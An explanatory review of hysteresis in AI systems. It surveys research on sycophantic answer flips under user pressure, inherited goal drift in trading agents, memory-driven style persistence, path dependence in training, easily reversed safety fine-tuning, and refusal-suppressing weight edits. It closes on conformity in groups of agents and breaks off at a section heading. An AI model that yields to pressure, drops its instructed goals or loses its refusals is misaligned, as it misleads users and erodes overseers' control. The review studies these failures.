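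The closest thing to a sweep test within a conversation is an experiment in *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026). A user argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, first weakly and then insistently, and finally asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman measured the probability that seven open-weight models assigned to the wrong answer at each stage, using 500 questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many fields.

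| Model and benchmark | Before pressure | Under strong pressure | After the reset request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Asking the model to ignore the pressure fully restored the original behaviour in only two of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Having the user retract the claim did no better, and asking the model to check its answer worked in three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and removing the pressure from the context worked in all 14.

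For five combinations with large effects, Shnaidman also removed the pressure in stages. With the full history, the probability of the wrong answer stayed 0.462 above its original level. Removing the strongest message reduced this excess to 0.408, removing the medium one as well reduced it to 0.278, and removing every message that carried pressure reduced it to 0.001.

If θ is the user's present position, this is hysteresis, with the transcript as the state. But deletion is almost certain to work, because it gives the model almost the same input as before the pressure. The experiment shows that old text still affects the model, not that the model has a habit that would survive without that text. The transcript also contained the model's own earlier agreement with the user, and Shnaidman notes that the design doesn't separate the influence of that agreement from the user's influence. Deleting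 only the user's messages could separate the two. The experiment also isn't a complete sweep, since the pressure rose in steps but ended all at once.

Strong enough opposing evidence can overcome the influence of the old text. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place but added trusted evidence for the correct answer, accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset. This resembles moving θ past its old value to close a hysteresis loop. However, the evidence came from the benchmark's answers, so a real user would rarely have anything as reliable.

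The influence of old text does not always fade with time. In tests for *StateWise* (2026), which studies instructions that change during a conversation, a model went back to following withdrawn instructions on 9% to 13% of later turns, with no trend from turn to turn. If the influence of the old instructions had been fading, these relapses would have become less frequent as the conversation went on.

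In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated how refusals, sycophancy and factual errors persist across turns. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it continues from one turn to the next to the probability that it stays absent. This sum is 1 if nothing carries over between turns. It averaged 1.31 across six datasets and three open models, and was close to 1.6 for refusals. In a two-state Markov chain, the excess over 1 is the fraction of an initial difference that survives each turn. An excess of 0.31 leaves only 3% after three turns, and the refusal excess of 0.59 leaves 7% after five. If the behaviours follow such a chain, two conversations that start differently soon become statistically alike, so the effect of history is a delay rather than lasting hysteresis.

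Some of the excess may come from similarity between neighboring questions rather than from history. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar questions even if it sees each in a fresh context. Carry-over weakened when the topics jumped around, but this would happen under either explanation. Asking the questions in the same order, each in its own conversation, would show how much of the apparent persistence comes from the questions.

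Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, varied how long old text stayed in a model's context. GPT-4o-mini continued its own output for 30 steps, and partway through, Kaplanski inserted a passage that took the text in a different direction. The model's context held either the entire history or only the latest 12,000 characters, in which case the passage usually dropped out before the end. A 400-token passage moved the text out of its original cluster of similar texts and kept it out until the end in about 36% of runs with the limited context and about half of runs with the full history. A 1,500-token passage did so in 75% to 80% of runs with the full history.

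The effect therefore depended heavily on whether the model could still read the passage. With the limited window, about 16% of runs stayed in their new cluster after the passage was gone. This could reflect a self-sustaining habit, but it could also be chance, because two runs with no inserted passage ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

### Goals carried over in the transcript

An agent can also pick up a goal from its own record of actions. To study this, Arike and colleagues had language models trade shares in a simulation in *Technical Report* (2025). The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, instructed the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions. Agents drifted further from their final goal when they had first spent longer pursuing a different, temporary one.

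*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps, even when they received messages urging them to abandon their goal. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. The newer models had no part in the earlier decisions, so the transcript alone was enough to pass on the drift.

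In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch during the remaining ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually did too. Very few runs mixed the two goals.

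This looks more like two stable behaviours than Shnaidman's results do, because an agent that keeps seeking profit adds more profit-seeking to its transcript. But all 15 original steps remained in the context, and the messages in the second phase pushed the agent towards profit. The researchers could test for a self-sustaining habit by deleting the first 15 steps and checking whether the agent still sought profit.

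In a third experiment, the agents had to pursue low emissions first and then profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, many of the newer models invested new money for profit but did not sell the environmental shares already in the portfolio. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. Clearing the transcript would leave those shares in place, so an agent's state can include changes it has made outside the transcript.

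### Restoring an edited self-description

In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam edited an agent's self-description, let the agent store memories, and then restored the baseline description while keeping the memories, to test whether the agent would return to its old behaviour. The baseline description told GPT-4.1-mini to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited one told it to be concise and decisive and to minimise caveats. While the edited description was in place, a simulated user repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent decided which exchanges to store.

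The agent answered five workplace questions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 on how strongly they showed the concise, decisive style and on how well they matched the description in effect at the time.

| Condition | Self-description | Stored memories | Decisive style | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Baseline | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
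| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Baseline | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam defines the hysteresis ratio as the share of the change that remains after the description is back to normal:

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

These figures come from one model family and five tasks, with a model acting as judge. Interpreting them is a bigger problem, because the agent was given conflicting text after the revert. Its self-description was cautious, but its memories were of a user who had asked it to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. Its score fell between the two extremes, as we would expect from a memoryless model following conflicting text.

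The experiment shows that memory can outweigh a self-description, but not that the temporary edit caused the lasting change. It had no control agent that kept the cautious description throughout, and such an agent might also have stored the user's requests and given the same answers afterwards.

The original version of the paper, from April 2026, relied on this experiment. A later version added a pilot that tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, without a judge. Tallam measured how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same task, rather than how decisive it was. By a measure of difference in meaning, GPT-4o-mini's reverted answers were on average 0.78 times as far from the control as its answers with both the edit and the memory. The ratio for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.80. These ratios are not comparable with 0.68, because distance reflects any change in an answer,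 not only changes in decisiveness.

The pilot's memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that did not depend on the edited description. An agent given those items but never the edited description would have had the same input as the reverted agent. The pilot therefore shows that adding 50 short answers to the context changes what a model writes, but it can't show hysteresis from the edit. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 575 after the revert, perhaps partly because the model imitated those short answers.

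Tallam planned a larger follow-up with a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. The agent's input is then identical to the control's, so, as Tallam notes, the drift is zero by construction if the two calls share a random seed and near zero otherwise. This condition can confirm that the agent stores nothing elsewhere, but it can't show whether the content of the memories matters or any added text would have the same effect. The follow-up also includes a condition with neutral filler of the same length, which can distinguish these explanations.

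### An agent with a built-in mood

In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, software estimated the emotional tone of each exchange, used it to update the agent's numerical mood and described the mood in the next prompt. Every agent went through the same 25-turn conversation, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The loop area was 4.36 with simple persistence, 6.85 with moderate inertia and 21.19 with high inertia.

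The researcher built this dependence on the past into the update rule. If a is the mood, u its most recent change, s the tone of the conversation and μ the inertia, then at each turn

new u = μu + (1 − μ)(s − a), and new a = a + new u.

When the tone s is constant, the mood a has only one resting value, a = s. The rule implies that a disturbance shrinks on average by a factor of √μ per turn, so it falls to a tenth of its size after about 21 turns at the moderate setting (μ = 0.8) and about 90 turns at the high setting (μ = 0.95). The conversation was much too short for the high-inertia agent to settle, and in all five runs its mood failed to recover. With simple persistence, μ was 0, which makes the mood equal to the tone one turn earlier.

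The update rule alone therefore produces only delay. But the mood also affected the agent's replies, and gloomy replies could lower the measured tone and keep the mood low. If this feedback were strong enough, it could create two stable moods, like the two habits when k is above 2. To test this, an experimenter would have to hold the user's tone constant for much longer than 25 turns after the hostile phase. The area also compares the mood at different times in the conversation instead of at the same tone, so it is not a sweep test.

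### Shrinking a memory and restoring it

In *CrystalMem*, Wu and Huang (2026) swept the amount of memory available to agents that learn by storing experience. They reduced this control parameter from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%, then raised it back through the same steps, measuring the agent's performance at each one. They tested Qwen2.5-7B in seven environments, including long conversations, web tasks and a simulated household, with five random seeds.

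Four existing kinds of memory system recovered only 0.71 to 0.89 of their original performance when the full budget returned. CrystalMem, which Wu and Huang designed, recovered 0.984.

| Memory system | Performance at 25% memory, relative to the start | Loss after full memory returned, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the least recently used entries | 0.585 | 17.5 |
| Summarize entries at one level (Mem0) | 0.703 | 12.4 |
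| Compress entries in stages, without rebuilding | 0.755 | 10.1 |
| Keep the most valuable entries (CURATOR) | 0.790 | 6.6 |
| CrystalMem | 0.841 | 1.1 |

Wu and Huang also proved a lower bound on the expected loss for a system that can only keep or delete entries. Let uₑ be the performance that depends on entry e, and pₑ the highest probability that the agent encounters the same material again during the recovery. Compared with an agent whose memory never shrank, the expected loss is at least the sum of uₑ(1 − pₑ) over the deleted entries. For example, deleting an entry worth 2 percentage points with a 10% chance of reappearing adds 1.8 points to the sum. Choosing carefully what to delete reduces the sum but can't make it zero if any useful entry is deleted and might not return.

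CrystalMem avoids this limit by compressing entries through four levels of detail and deleting them only as a last resort. When space frees up, a model rebuilds an entry from what remains of it, and the system accepts the result only if it agrees with facts recorded before the compression.

This is hysteresis in the strict sense, since performance at the same budget depends on whether the budget was ever smaller. The agents behave differently because they have lost useful text, not because of leftover text or a habit that renews itself. Their performance can settle at many different levels, depending on which entries survived. A slower recovery helps only if it gives the agent more chances to encounter the lost material again.

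## Training history stored in a model's weights

The agents in the previous section kept their history in text, while their weights stayed the same. Training changes the weights, and those changes affect every later conversation. In this section θ is a training setting, such as the data, the reward or the strength of a penalty. A model shows hysteresis if restoring the old setting and training again doesn't bring back the old behaviour.

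### Training as local search

A network's loss, L, measures how badly it performs on its training data, so we can treat −L as the payoff. Gradient training works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights slightly downhill:

new w = w − α∇L(w).

Here w is the list of weights, ∇L is the list of slopes, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. This is the cyclist's hill climbing with up to billions of weights instead of one position. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data, so the slopes contain errors that act like the random nudges to the cyclist.

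Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, therefore carries the model's history forward, and a reward change that makes the optimal policy jump may leave the model's own policy close to where it was. Retraining from scratch starts from new random weights, so the earlier model's weights don't affect the odds of each result. History can still enter through the training data, for example if the data include text that the earlier model wrote.

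*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the two procedures at different strengths of an L2 penalty, which adds to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Too strong a penalty makes a network inaccurate. Networks that kept their weights from one strength to the next stayed accurate at penalties where many networks trained from scratch were inaccurate. Near the transition, only some of the networks trained from scratch found the accurate solution.

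### Barriers, flat sets and unfinished training

A model's weights can preserve its training history in three ways. The one most like the cyclist's case is metastability, in which a barrier of higher loss separates the current solution from a better one.

History can also survive without a barrier if many settings of the weights are equally good. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Task A requires u + v = 1, and task B requires u = 0. Training on A moves both weights equally, to ½. Training on B then moves u back to 0 but leaves v at ½, however long it continues, because v has no effect on task B. The model now does exactly what it did at the start on task B, but if training on A resumes, it has only half of the original error to correct, and it ends at u = ¼ and v = ¾ instead of ½ and ½.

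The solutions in this flat set are tied, like the two formats in the earlier example of the grader, so nothing is metastable.

Finally, training may stop before the weights have settled. If each step removes 1% of the remaining error, then 13% of any initial difference is left after 200 steps and 2% after 400. Strictly, this is delay rather than hysteresis, but the two are indistinguishable in a short experiment.

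| What preserves the history | Effect of longer training at the same θ, without noise | What else can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier | None | Enough noise, or moving θ past a fold |
| A flat set | None | A penalty that favours one solution, or random drift |
| Unfinished training | The history fades | A larger learning rate, if training stays stable |

### Do large networks have bad local optima?

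The cyclist may be a misleading model of a large network. The cyclist has only one position to choose, so a dip on each side is enough to trap them. A network can move in many directions, and a solution traps it only if every one of them makes the loss worse. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) summarizes proofs that this never happens at a suboptimal solution in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because under certain conditions every local minimum of their loss is a global minimum.

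Some practical networks also show no sign of getting stuck. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct a flame from laser measurements, using a regularization weight that affects the final reconstruction. The weight either stayed at 10⁻⁸ throughout training or started at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁶ and switched to 10⁻⁸ halfway. Ten networks were trained per condition. After the switch, the networks that had started with a different weight quickly joined the same path as the others and moved toward the same end point.

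But the result for linear networks is about the loss alone, and adding a penalty can create traps. Consider a model that multiplies its input by three weights in turn. Let y be the product of the weights, and suppose the correct value of y is 0.8. With an L2 penalty of strength θ, training minimizes

½(y − 0.8)² + (θ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

For any positive θ, setting all three weights to zero is a local optimum. Raising them all to a small value ε increases y by only ε³, while the penalty grows in proportion to ε², so a small step away from zero always makes the result worse. A second, useful solution has y above zero. It is better than the zero solution while θ is below about 0.295, and it disappears at a fold when θ reaches about 0.351.

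As θ rises slowly, y shrinks to 0.2 and then drops to 0. If θ then falls to 0.1, the useful solution has a lower total than the zero solution (0.12 versus 0.32), but without noise the model stays at zero for every positive θ. This is a one-way switch like those in Kikuchi's gene networks, and it requires depth. With two weights instead of three, y shrinks smoothly to zero and, if perturbed even slightly, grows back along the same path as θ falls.

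*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds several local minima of this kind in deeper linear networks, and notes that noise can free a network from one but rarely does. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how long the escape takes. Their network had three layers of weights and two features to learn, one slightly weaker than the other. From random weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). From a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) where it had learned only the stronger feature under a heavier penalty, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. From a checkpoint where it had learned neither, it took more than 10,000. The training settings were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the starting weights.

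The waiting time grew exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. The escape law for the noisy cyclist suggests this result, since larger batches and smaller steps both reduce noise. This is good evidence for trapping, but the height of the barrier is less certain. Ersoy and Wiesner calculated a barrier of about 0.003 along the easiest route but inferred 0.15 from the waiting times, and they attribute the difference to the network's many other weights. They also give two values for the penalty in the main experiment, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption.

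They propose that the same mechanism explains grokking, in which a network does well on its training data long before it suddenly starts to do well on new data. This explanation is more speculative, because they trapped their networks deliberately, whereas grokking happens in networks that start from random weights.

So barriers exist in some networks, but we don't know how common they are in large language models. Even without barriers, weights would still store training history through flat sets and unfinished training, because neither requires a bad optimum. Flat sets should be more extensive in larger networks. If a billion weights have to satisfy a million numerical requirements, they can typically move in at least 999 million independent directions without violating any of them.

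### Bayesian jumps and gradient training

Bayesian learning is a global counterpart to gradient training. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of keeping a single setting. It starts with a prior distribution, and after n examples it multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−nL), where L is that setting's loss. This makes settings with a high loss improbable and produces the posterior distribution. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for large networks, but Chen and colleagues could sample it for a very small one.

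Their network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each input has an arrow in the plane, and in the solutions that matter, the tips of the arrows are the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six, so it has a lower loss, but it requires more precise weights.

The free-energy formula describes how the posterior trades these off. For the region of weights around each solution, the free energy is approximately

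F = nL + λ ln n + c,

and the region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F). The first term is the loss, which counts for more with every example. The second is a charge for complexity, where λ is the local learning coefficient. As n grows, only weights very close to the solution still fit the data about as well as the solution itself, and the volume of those weights shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). A solution with many flat directions has a small λ and loses volume slowly. The constant c mostly reflects the prior in this calculation.

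| Solution | Loss L | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's loss is about 0.0206 lower per example than the pentagon's, but its complexity term is higher by 1.5 ln n and its constant term by 2.75. The two free energies are equal at n = 601 examples. At 500 examples the pentagon's region is about six times as probable as the hexagon's, and at 700 the odds are roughly reversed. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

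This change is steep but has no hysteresis, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data.

In one gradient-training experiment, Chen and colleagues fixed the data at 1,000 examples and started most runs near a square. The loss stayed level for long periods while the weights were near a known polygon or a variant of one, and dropped suddenly between these periods. As the loss fell, the estimated complexity rose. But they never saw training pass from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though, by the formula, the hexagon's region was about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon's. They suggest that such a step may be very rare, or that a barrier may separate the two.

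They therefore proposed a link in one direction only. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some amount of data. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they observed and were inconclusive for two that would occur with very little data.

Later work has found further examples of the pattern but has not established why it occurs. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a similar formula for reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Their formula replaces the loss with regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy. They then trained a network to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese that was often in the top-left corner. As training progressed, the mouse first moved up or left at random,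 then headed for the corner, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at the transitions between these behaviors, while the estimated complexity rose.

Other explanations in which networks learn simple behaviour first would also fit this pattern, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between the posterior and gradient training is still open. In every run, after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimated complexity gradually declined while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. This is direct evidence of a flat set, because training was still moving the weights among settings that produced nearly the same policy.

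Theorists disagree more about what to expect than about the facts. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect gradient training to end at the solutions that Bayesian theory favours, but notes growing evidence that it does. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late in training the weights follow something like a flattened version of the posterior, restricted to the regions that training can reach. Those regions depend on where training starts, so the final weights can still depend on training history. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), for example, the Bayesian theory matched ordinary training only after the researchers discarded the runs that got stuck at poor minima.

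### A preference-training experiment with two paths

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the most direct test of path dependence in a language model. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, measured against a reference copy of the model. A setting called β controls the balance between following the preferences and staying close to the reference. Pollanen describes a higher β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, whereas in the standard derivation of DPO a higher β holds the model closer to the reference. This difference doesn't affect the comparison of paths.

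Pollanen trained Mistral-7B to the same final β by two paths. One used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Each score below is the log-probability per token of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, averaged over a few test questions and five random seeds.

| Test | Directly to β = 0.01 | Through β = 0.02 first | p-value (paired t-test) |
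|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

A rank test, which makes weaker assumptions about the data, gives p = 0.0625 for the logic scores. This is the lowest two-sided p-value possible with five pairs, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop is probably not due to chance, since the score fell for all five seeds, but the logic score is based on only three questions.

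A bigger problem is that the path through β = 0.02 was also twice as long. Pollanen says the extra training makes the result more striking, but this assumes that more training should help, when it could equally have lowered the score. In a separate set of single runs, 200 steps straight from the original model gave logic scores of +0.04 at β = 0.01 and −0.02 at β = 0.02. If the model had only kept some of the effect of β = 0.02, we would expect a score between those two, but the longer path ended below both. Scores vary enough between seeds that this is only a hint that the extra training lowered the score.

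Training at β = 0.01 for all 400 steps, with the same seeds, would show whether the extra steps or the time at β = 0.02 caused the drop in the logic score. If the score still fell to about −0.12, the cause would be the extra steps. If it stayed near +0.29, the cause would be the time at β = 0.02. Researchers would then need to extend the final phase on both paths. If the gap between the paths closed, that would suggest unfinished training. If it stopped shrinking before it closed, that would suggest a barrier or a flat set.

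### Rebound and faster relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models toward a behavior, then away from it, then toward it again. In the safety experiment, they fine-tuned a model on safe responses to harmful requests, then on unsafe responses, then on the safe ones again. They ran similar experiments with positive and negative film reviews, and with harmful advice that makes a model misbehave more widely.

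The reverse training quickly brought the models back to about their original scores, however long the forward training had lasted. This happened in both directions. For example, a few steps on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour that bad advice had caused.

To explain this, Huang and colleagues split the effect of each training step into two parts. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a safe one. In their simplest case, with answers one token long, S changes at a rate proportional to

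S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive).

The drive is the overlap between the training data and the model's aligned answers, minus the overlap between the data and its other answers. The rebound depends on the model alone:

rebound = −S·a + (1 − S)·b,

where a measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are and b does the same for the rest. Each is 1 if there is a single answer and 1/m if m answers are equally likely. Suppose S is 0.9 and b is 0.1. If the model always refuses in the same words, the rebound is −0.89. If it chooses equally among ten refusals, the rebound is only −0.08. The formula therefore predicts that safety training on narrow data will be easier to reverse.

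"Rebound" describes how a model responds to further training, including training on unrelated data. The weights don't change when nobody is training the model. Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to responses in ten different styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This agrees with the theory, although the researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

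The models did not return to their original condition, even though their behaviour so far appears to reverse without hysteresis. For the last stage, Huang and colleagues started each model from the point in the reverse training where its score matched its original value, to within half a percentage point in the safety and review experiments. The models that had received more forward training the first time relearned faster.

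They also measured the average log-probability per token that the matched models gave to the first-stage data. These are the figures for Gemma-2-2B in one of three seeds.

| Steps of forward training | Positive film reviews | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.000 | −1.376 |
| 128 | −2.893 | −1.152 |
| 256 | −2.885 | −1.103 |
| 512 | −2.881 | −1.064 |
| 1,024 | −2.874 | −1.041 |

The model with 0 steps had no reverse training either, so part of the first increase may come from it. Training on thousands of negative reviews should make any film review more probable. The steady rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is clearer evidence of a trace. The rise in probability per token is small for the reviews, at about 2%, and about 12% for the safe responses. The other two seeds showed the same pattern on these two tasks.

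A flat set would explain how the trace survives. The safety score depends only on the total probability of safe answers, so training can restore that total while leaving a different mixture of answers within it. Huang and colleagues compare this to weights that training on a new task doesn't change, like v in the two-weight model. Unfinished training may also contribute, because they deliberately used the models at the point when the scores matched. Continuing the reverse training for much longer would show whether the trace levels off or disappears, which would distinguish these explanations.

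An experimenter who compared only safety scores would see no hysteresis in these models, even though the models would respond differently to the next round of training. A model that once learned to misbehave may pass the same tests as before but be easier to corrupt again.

### Behaviour that recovers without undoing an edit

Weights can also retain traces of a behaviour that a model has largely stopped showing. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited the weights of five models to suppress refusals. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests, then changed the weights to remove or weaken the signal along it. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

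They then fine-tuned the edited models for 1,024 steps on a general question-and-answer dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%. Averaged over the models, the edit lost 69% of its effect on behaviour. Yet the weights regained only about 1% of the strength that the edit had removed along the edited direction. The average across all the experiments, which included a second type of edit and a second type of training, was 0.4%.

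The models were evidently refusing by some other means, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. They also did not test whether the edited direction still influenced refusals. Recovery ranged from slightly under half of the effect in one model to all of it in another. When the further training used a different method and different data, the refusal rate stayed at 7%, so recovery depended on what that training rewarded.

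Many settings of the weights can therefore produce similar behaviour, and training can restore a behaviour without returning the weights to their earlier values. Because the edit remained in the weights even though the model refused harmful requests, an inspector who checked only the weights or only the behaviour could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Restoring a saved checkpoint

Developers can avoid these uncertainties by restoring a checkpoint from before the change. This resets the weights directly, without a search that might stop at a barrier, settle at a different point in a flat set, or end too soon.

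According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and returned users to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was still testing new fixes at that point, so it could restore the old behaviour before it knew how to remove the sycophancy by training.

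Restoring a checkpoint also discards any improvements from the later training, and the next update may repeat the mistake. How much history carries over to that update depends on where its training starts. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's description of starting from a pre-trained base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant. This leaves out the weight changes from an earlier update's assistant training, but the data could still carry over some of that update's influence, for instance if they included users' ratings of the sycophantic answers.

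Restoring an earlier checkpoint of a model replaces only its weights. Conversations and memory files from the withdrawn version remain, so the restored version may still read and imitate what the withdrawn version wrote.

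## Hysteresis in groups of AI agents

A group of agents can show hysteresis even if no member retains anything from the past. Each member's circumstances include what the others are doing now, and restoring the outside conditions does not restore the others' behavior.

Suppose 50 cyclists share a path, and each prefers the side that most of the others use. Let m be the share of riders on the right minus the share on the left, and θ again measure how much better the surface is on the right. For any rider, going right beats going left by θ + m. One rider at a time looks at the path and takes the better side, without remembering which side they used before. If everyone is on the left, m is −1, so nobody moves until θ passes 1. The first move makes the right side more attractive to the next rider, and soon everyone is on the right. They go back only when θ falls below −1. A cyclist alone on the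 path would switch at θ = 0 in both directions.

Each rider is a memoryless global optimizer, but the group has memory because its state is the set of all riders' positions, and only one position changes at a time.

### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in language models. They ran groups of 50 copies of the same model, each starting with one of two opinions. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49 and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent saw neither its own previous opinion nor any earlier exchange, and the prompt gave it no reason to agree with the others. They also shuffled the list and gave every agent a new random name at each step.

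The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from open and closed borders to pizza and pasta. For the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended near agreement on one opinion and some on the other. When 90% did, the group kept that opinion in almost every run.

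The result depended on the topic and the model. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of Gemma 3 27B moved to renewable energy from every starting point. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification even when most agents started with the other opinion.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opinion it would not have reached from an even split, whichever opinion that is. Replacing the agents of such a group one by one with fresh copies would not help, because every agent already answers as a fresh copy would, and each newcomer would read the same list of opinions.

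### The pull of the majority against the model's leaning

To explain these results, the researchers measured how an agent's answer depends on the opinions it sees. Let m now be the share of agents with opinion A minus the share with opinion B. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

for almost all models and pairs. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the pull of the majority: at β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high β it nearly always follows the group unless its own leaning outweighs the majority. The leaning is h, which is positive if the model favours A. An agent with h = 0.1 is equally likely to choose either opinion when 45% of the group supports A and 55% supports B.

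The average opinion of agents who have just answered is 2P − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group therefore comes to rest where

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet, with h as the external magnetic field. With k equal to 2β, it also describes the agent from the section on conversation history, which imitated its own last answers. In a group, each agent imitates the other agents' current answers instead of its own past ones.

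To find when there are two stable outcomes, we can solve for the leaning that makes a given m a resting value:

h = artanh(m)/β − m,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is at most 1, the right-hand side always rises with m, so each leaning has only one resting value. If β is above 1, it falls over a middle range of m, and some leanings have three resting values. As with the cyclist's two peaks and the dip between them, only the outer two are stable.

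The edges of the middle range are where the slope, 1/[β(1 − m²)] − 1, equals zero, which gives m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation for h gives the largest leaning that allows two stable outcomes:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 1.5, the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658. Dividing 0.658 by 1.5 gives 0.439, and subtracting that from 0.577 gives an h_c of about 0.138. A group can be held against its own leaning only if the leaning is smaller than h_c.

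| Pull of the majority, β | Largest leaning, h_c | Chance that an agent with this leaning picks its favoured opinion when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.138 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.266 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.434 | 93% |

With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, for example, the group can settle with 95% of agents supporting A or with 88% supporting B. It reaches the B majority if fewer than about 34% support A at the start.

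For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the region with two stable outcomes, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 random pairs for each model ten times each, starting with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay there, while groups outside it returned to the model's leaning.

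### Stubborn agents and the measured loop

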